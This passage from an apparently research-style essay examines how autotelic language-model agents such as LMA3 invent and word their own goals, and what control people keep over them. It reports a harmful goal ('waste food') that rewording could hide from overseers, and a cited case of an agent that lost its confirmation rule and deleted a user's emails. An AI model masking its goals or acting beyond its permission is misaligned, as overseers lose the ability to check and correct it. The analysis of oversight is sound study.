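If the same pattern continued through further chains, and $s$ lay between −1 and 1, the property would settle at $I/(1-s)$. They call this point an attractor and define its strength as $1-s$. Suppose the property is reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, with $I = 8$ and $s = 0.2$, so the strength is 0.8. Texts that start at 20 and 5 years would end the first chain at 12 and 9, and both would approach 10 if the retelling continued.

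Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, but this is a weak result because any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one. The differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The final text depended less on the original when the models had more freedom.

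This is relevant to LMA3's goal generator, because its instructions are much closer to asking it to take inspiration than to rephrase. An attractor might partly explain why the generator kept proposing recipes, although the kitchen setting alone would explain much of that.

The relabeller bases each description on a transcript of what happened, whereas the models in the telephone game saw only the previous text. Agents that reread their own notes, as Eko does, are closer to the models in the telephone game, but Eko can also check a note against the island.

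Another limit of the comparison is that Perez and colleagues measured tone, difficulty and length, but not whether a text kept its meaning. A chain could change a story completely without changing any of these properties, or change all of them and keep the story. Their texts were also full passages, whereas a goal is usually a few words.

The drop in toxicity suggests that rewriting might also soften the wording of agents' goals, though nobody seems to have tested this. "Waste food" might become "clear out the fridge", with the same commands stored under the new name, and people would no longer see "waste", the one word that could have warned them.

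### Words tied to outcomes

IMAGINE's agents could correct their mistake about plants because their reward function checked for a change in size, and a cactus's size does not depend on what the agent was trying to do or how anyone would describe the attempt. In LMA3, the game's messages provide a similar check for "slice" and "open", but no message indicates that the kitchen is tidy.

A test like this doesn't have to be perfect. If IMAGINE's test had LMA3's error rates and its mistakes were random, bringing water to a plant would earn a reward 91% of the time and bringing food 9% of the time. A policy trained on thousands of attempts would still learn to bring water. LMA3's memory can't average out random mistakes in this way, because it keeps a single accepted attempt. Even averaging can't remove a consistent mistake, such as always counting a raised lamp neck as growth.

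The game generator also relied on observed outcomes. Two of its 89 measures of a game checked whether anyone had met the conditions in the game's rules in 382 recordings of people playing in the room. The generator's results were substantially worse without these measures.

It therefore seems sensible for an agent to prefer goals whose words it can tie to something measurable, but such words tend to be concrete. "Grow" and "slice" keep their meaning well when measured, while "tidy" is reduced to whether a knife is in a drawer. Abstract goals are the hardest to judge correctly, yet they were a large part of the reason for using human language.

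### Dropping goals on which the judges disagree

Colas and colleagues proposed another safeguard for IMAGINE but did not test it. The agent would train several reward functions instead of one. For each imagined goal, it would use them all to judge the same recorded attempts. If the goal follows clearly from sentences the agent knows, their results should match. If it is meaningless, their results may well differ, and the agent could drop the goal. Colas and colleagues expected an efficient filter to improve imagination drastically, because agents had gained less from imagination when more of their goals were meaningless.

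Checking whether the functions agree is attractive because it needs no help from a person, but they can also agree about a meaningless goal. For example, they might all reject every attempt at "go bottom top". To avoid this, the agent would have to look for goals that the functions sometimes accept, and accept in the same cases. That stricter rule would also remove "grow red lamp", which is meaningful but impossible. It might remove some good goals too, because the functions have to extrapolate furthest for the most original goals and may disagree about them only because they have not been trained enough.

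An agent could also use agreement to check individual verdicts. Take two judges with LMA3's error rates, and suppose again that the agent has really reached one claimed goal in ten. If the judges err independently and the agent stores a skill only when both accept it, the false share of accepted goals falls from 47% to about 8%:

$$\frac{0.09^2 \times 0.9}{0.91^2 \times 0.1 + 0.09^2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.08$$

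In return, the agent misses about 17% of its real successes instead of 9%. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the second judge leaves the false share at 47%. Reward functions that learn from the same partner's descriptions are likely to share many mistakes. If several functions all learned "grow" from the household fern, they could easily all count the lamp as having grown when the robot pulled up its neck.

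## How much control do people keep over goals an agent words for itself?

If an agent's own judges make the same mistakes, the obvious outside check is a person who reads its goals. Researchers disagree about how much control this would give people. Some of their arguments are about autotelic agents, and others are about open-ended AI, a wider class of systems that keep producing new things without a fixed objective.

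### What people gain from goals in words

After a run of LMA3, anyone could search its roughly 9,000 goals for the word "waste" and find "waste food". RIG's goals are lists of numbers, so an inspector would have to turn them back into images and look through the images. Wording goals also makes them easier to correct, because a person can object to a goal in the same language the agent uses to store it.

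Sigaud and colleagues compare autotelic agents to children. Parents can't fully control a child's behaviour, but they influence it by teaching, and people could likewise influence an agent that still chooses its own goals. An agent that lives among people will also need skills specific to a region or social group, which Sigaud and colleagues think it can learn only by interacting with people from that region or group. In the LMA3 paper, Colas and colleagues imagine agents that adopt people's goals, modify and combine them, and perhaps influence people's goals in return.

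In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) focus mainly on the dangers, but they also explain why departing from a designer's objective can be good. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about justice. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from such departures. They add that people can sometimes shape what an open-ended process has produced, as breeders did when they made foxes tame in only 30 generations.

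So far, though, people can't discuss goals with most of these agents. Sigaud and colleagues list what a teachable agent must be able to do, including tell a tutor what it has understood and ask questions. IMAGINE can't do this, and neither can the two block-moving agents they assess, DECSTR and GANGSTR.

### Why readable goals may not be enough

Ecoffet and colleagues separate what designers want from what their algorithm rewards. In ordinary machine learning, the two are usually close, since a designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended system, the reward is a guess about what will lead to good results. Designing such a system is like regulating an economy, and interventions in complex systems often go wrong. For example, people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, but the toads did great ecological damage without solving it.

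LMA3's designers want agents to learn skills that people care about, but its relabeller looks for interesting or creative goals. The prompts contain nothing about harm or waste, so "waste food" is an acceptable goal.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that the trouble follows from what open-endedness means. They borrow their definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a paper that advocates such systems. Let $A_t$ be what the system produces at time $t$, $M_t$ what an observer has learned by watching until then, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error in the observer's predictions. The system is novel if

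$$\forall\, t < t' \;\; \exists\, t^* > t' : \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t'})\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_t, A_{t^*})\big]$$

An observer who stops watching such an agent at time $t$ will always meet something harder to predict later. Nobody could list the agent's goals in advance, and a safety check it passes today would not cover the goals it invents next year.

The definition also requires, however, that observers predict better the longer they watch. It therefore supports continual checking and does not show that control must fail. Whether people can learn as fast as the agent invents goals remains an open question. IMAGINE and LMA3 also seem to fall well short of the definition. IMAGINE's rule produced 136 new sentences, which someone could read in ten minutes, and LMA3's goal generator kept proposing recipes.

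Sheth and colleagues also claim that a system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together, so improving any two must make the third worse. They call this structural, but they argue for it mainly by example. Their main case is a collection of add-on skills for software agents that grew past 5,400 entries while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that safety can lag behind fast growth, but not that it has to. They advise designers to decide openly how much novelty to allow, with more freedom in games and art than in robotics or medicine, and this advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

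Sheth and colleagues also answer some objections, including that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain, or that constraints may destroy what makes them useful. They reply that they want early safety analysis rather than broad restrictions. That addresses the worry about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the constraints would work.

### Wording and conduct

People can control which sentences an agent adopts as goals, or what it does while pursuing them. In DECSTR, a sentence such as "put the red block close to the blue block" fits many arrangements, and the agent learns to pick one that is easy to reach from the current layout. This flexibility is useful, but a person who approves the sentence doesn't choose the arrangement or the movements that lead to it.

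Sheth and colleagues' measure of risk helps to explain why this matters. They define the estimated risk of a new product $A$ as

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A) \mid M_t\big]$$

where $h(A)$ is the harm it does. The estimate depends on what the observer knows. To someone who sees only the wording, "waste food" will look worse than "clear out the fridge", even if the agent runs the same commands for both.

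One of LMA3's plans shows that a wasteful goal can sound reasonable. The goal was to "assemble a meal" of fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair. The plan was to fry the potato, cook the apple and put both on the chair, with no step for anyone to eat them.

Suppose LMA3 earned the label "waste food" by cooking a potato and putting it in the trash can. The available means of control would affect this case in different ways.

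### Choosing what to describe

The designers could delete every description that contains "waste", so that the agent would never practise a goal with that name. But the relabeller might also describe the same episode as "put a potato in the trash can", and the commands would then stay in memory under that description.

Results from IMAGINE suggest that leaving a goal out of the descriptions an agent hears gives people only weak control. The agent's partner never mentioned growing plants, yet the agent formed that goal by swapping words. Leaving out a word worked better, because an agent that never heard "flower" never imagined a goal about flowers, but this ruled out harmless flower goals too. The same method would hardly work on LMA3, whose language model already has the word "waste" in its vocabulary.

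The IMAGINE experiments varied the partner's descriptions and presence to study learning. The ScienceWorld study, in which a selective partner helped an agent make harder discoveries, was also meant to improve learning. Neither tested whether a partner could keep an agent away from a goal.

### Proposing goals just out of reach

A partner can also propose goals. Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Help Me Explore* with GANGSTR, a simulated robot arm facing five blocks. A goal is a list of 30 yes-or-no facts about whether each pair of blocks is close together and whether one is above the other. About 70,000 combinations are physically possible. The partner is a program that communicates goals in this format, so the agent has no language to interpret.

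The agent first discovers easy arrangements by acting at random. After that, in some episodes, a partner proposes a known arrangement and then an unknown one just beyond it. If the agent fails at the new arrangement, it remembers the pair. In the remaining episodes, it practises alone on either these remembered pairs or arrangements it found itself.

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of social episodes from none to all and ran each version five times. They measured success on 11 classes of arrangement, such as towers and pyramids. Agents without a partner never discovered stacks of four or five blocks. They found some other difficult arrangements, such as two separate stacks of two, but could not learn to reproduce them. Agents with a partner in 0.2% of episodes discovered every class. Agents with 5% or 20% social episodes learned faster than agents with only social episodes.

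This light guidance worked because the agent could remember the partner's proposals and rehearse them alone. At 0.2% guidance, agents that couldn't rehearse them struggled. At 20%, the partner ran out of stepping stones to suggest after about 30% of training, and the agent continued without it. Choosing goals by learning progress didn't replace the partner, even when the experimenters sorted the goals into classes for the agent.

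This is the best evidence that a little guidance can change which goals an agent masters. The guidance increased novelty, so control and creativity did not conflict here. But the partner could only add goals. If an agent like LMA3 had such a partner, the partner could propose "put the leftover potato in the fridge" and the agent might well learn to do it, but "waste food" would remain among the goals the agent had found itself.

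The partner also had a complete map of the possible arrangements and a list of those the agent had discovered. Nobody has such a map for a household. It would have to show which goals are one step away and also which ones people object to.

### Examples and standing instructions

LMA3's designers showed that rewriting a few examples in the relabeller's prompt could make its goals more varied and abstract. This is direct evidence that examples influence an agent's self-set goals, and again the result was more novelty. The designers could use the same method to discourage waste by adding an example in which a player throws away a good potato and the answer doesn't mention it. This would probably make the label "waste food" rarer but wouldn't rule it out, because examples only make some answers more likely. Nobody appears to have tested examples that discourage a kind of goal.

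A standing instruction states the rule directly, for instance "never adopt a goal that wastes food". Sheth and colleagues recommend such rules but acknowledge that they can't cover every unsafe behaviour. In LMA3, the best place for the rule might be the reward function's prompt, because the agent stores a described goal only after the reward function confirms it. The reward function could then reject "waste food" even if the relabeller had proposed it, and could reject "put a potato in the trash can" if it recognised this as waste.

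How much novelty is lost depends on how broadly the model applies the rule. A cautious model might also reject throwing away a spoiled potato, or any experiment with food that could fail. Even with the rule, LMA3 would still put potatoes in the trash can now and then, because it also tries random commands.

An instruction also has to last beyond the next run. Nachkov and colleagues occasionally told their file-system agent to prefer certain tasks because they were more novel. The agent adjusted its choices reasonably in the next run but did not save the feedback, so the adjustment was soon lost. These observations are informal, and the researchers asked for more novelty rather than forbidding anything. Their design also lets the agent modify or replace a task the user supplies.

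Losing an instruction can do harm when an agent acts outside a simulation. Sheth and colleagues cite a reported case in which an agent had been told to ask for confirmation before acting. It lost that instruction when software condensed its working context, and then began to delete a user's emails. LMA3 avoids this failure because every call to the language model includes the full prompt. An agent that can edit its own instructions could also rewrite such a rule.

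### Approving goals before pursuit

A person could read each goal and decide whether the agent may pursue it, and would probably refuse "waste food". In LMA3, however, the relabeller names goals after the agent has done something that appears to fit them. Refusing "waste food" would prevent the agent from practising it, but the agent would already have put a potato in the trash can. Only the combined goals that the goal generator proposes could be refused before the agent first tries them.

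The goal generator proposes about 6,000 goals in a run, which would take nearly 17 hours to read at ten seconds each. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that relying on human selection can be prohibitively expensive, and suggest training a model of human preferences to help. But language models were poor at predicting which machine-written mathematics problems people would find interesting, so a model that approves goals on people's behalf would need testing first.

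*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can't approve every action of an agent that takes long sequences of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing the requirements as the agent proves reliable. This is sensible for an agent that repeats similar tasks. An agent that invents goals is harder to trust on its record, because success with a hundred recipes is little evidence about its first goal of a new kind.

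Reviewers can also make poor decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approvals are useful for training only if somebody audits them against an independent measure of how good the oversight is. LMA3 would be unusually easy to audit because its skills are lists of commands and its kitchen never changes. A reviewer who approved "assemble a meal" could replay the list and see the food left on the chair. A robot in a real kitchen would be harder to audit because it would behave a little differently each time.

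Requiring human approval would probably also make an agent's goals less novel. "Pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher" is harmless in a text game, and odd goals like it make LMA3's list interesting, but a person who saw only those words might well reject it. Ecoffet and colleagues cite early experiments in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient, so the effect may depend on how people take part. Nobody seems to have measured it for agents that word their own goals.

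### Restricting the actions available

Removing an action works however the agent words its goal. If the kitchen had no command for putting food in the trash can, LMA3 could not put it there, deliberately or by accident, whether its goal was "waste food" or "clear out the fridge". This controls what the agent does and doesn't depend on a language model interpreting a rule correctly.

But whether a command wastes food depends on the food and on the agent's other actions. Throwing away a good potato takes the same command as throwing away a rotten one, so the agent would lose a useful skill along with the wasteful one. It could still waste food by cooking a meal and leaving it on a chair.

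*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* expresses hope that methods from ordinary reinforcement learning will help, including penalties for large side effects. In this kitchen, such a penalty would not easily separate waste from cooking, because slicing, frying or eating a potato changes it as permanently as throwing it away. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. Whether this works would depend on how closeness is measured, since "put the potato in the fridge" and "put the potato in the trash" differ by one word. They also suggest limiting how much each new product may differ from the last, which would slow the agent down by design.

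Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a simple test of whether an agent can explore widely and still avoid certain outcomes. The agent would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. Wasting food would be harder to rule out, because a crash is easy to detect and waste is partly a matter of judgement. Ecoffet and colleagues describe their proposals as research directions and say they offer "few confident recommendations".

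Every run of LMA3 took place in a narrow kitchen environment, and nobody compared it with a less restrictive one. If the kitchen is why the goal generator kept to recipes, the restriction made its goals less novel. Colas and colleagues expect the environment to become the main bottleneck as goal generation improves, and propose moving to open worlds such as Minecraft. An agent there could do much more, and its designers would have to replace the limits that the kitchen had imposed automatically.
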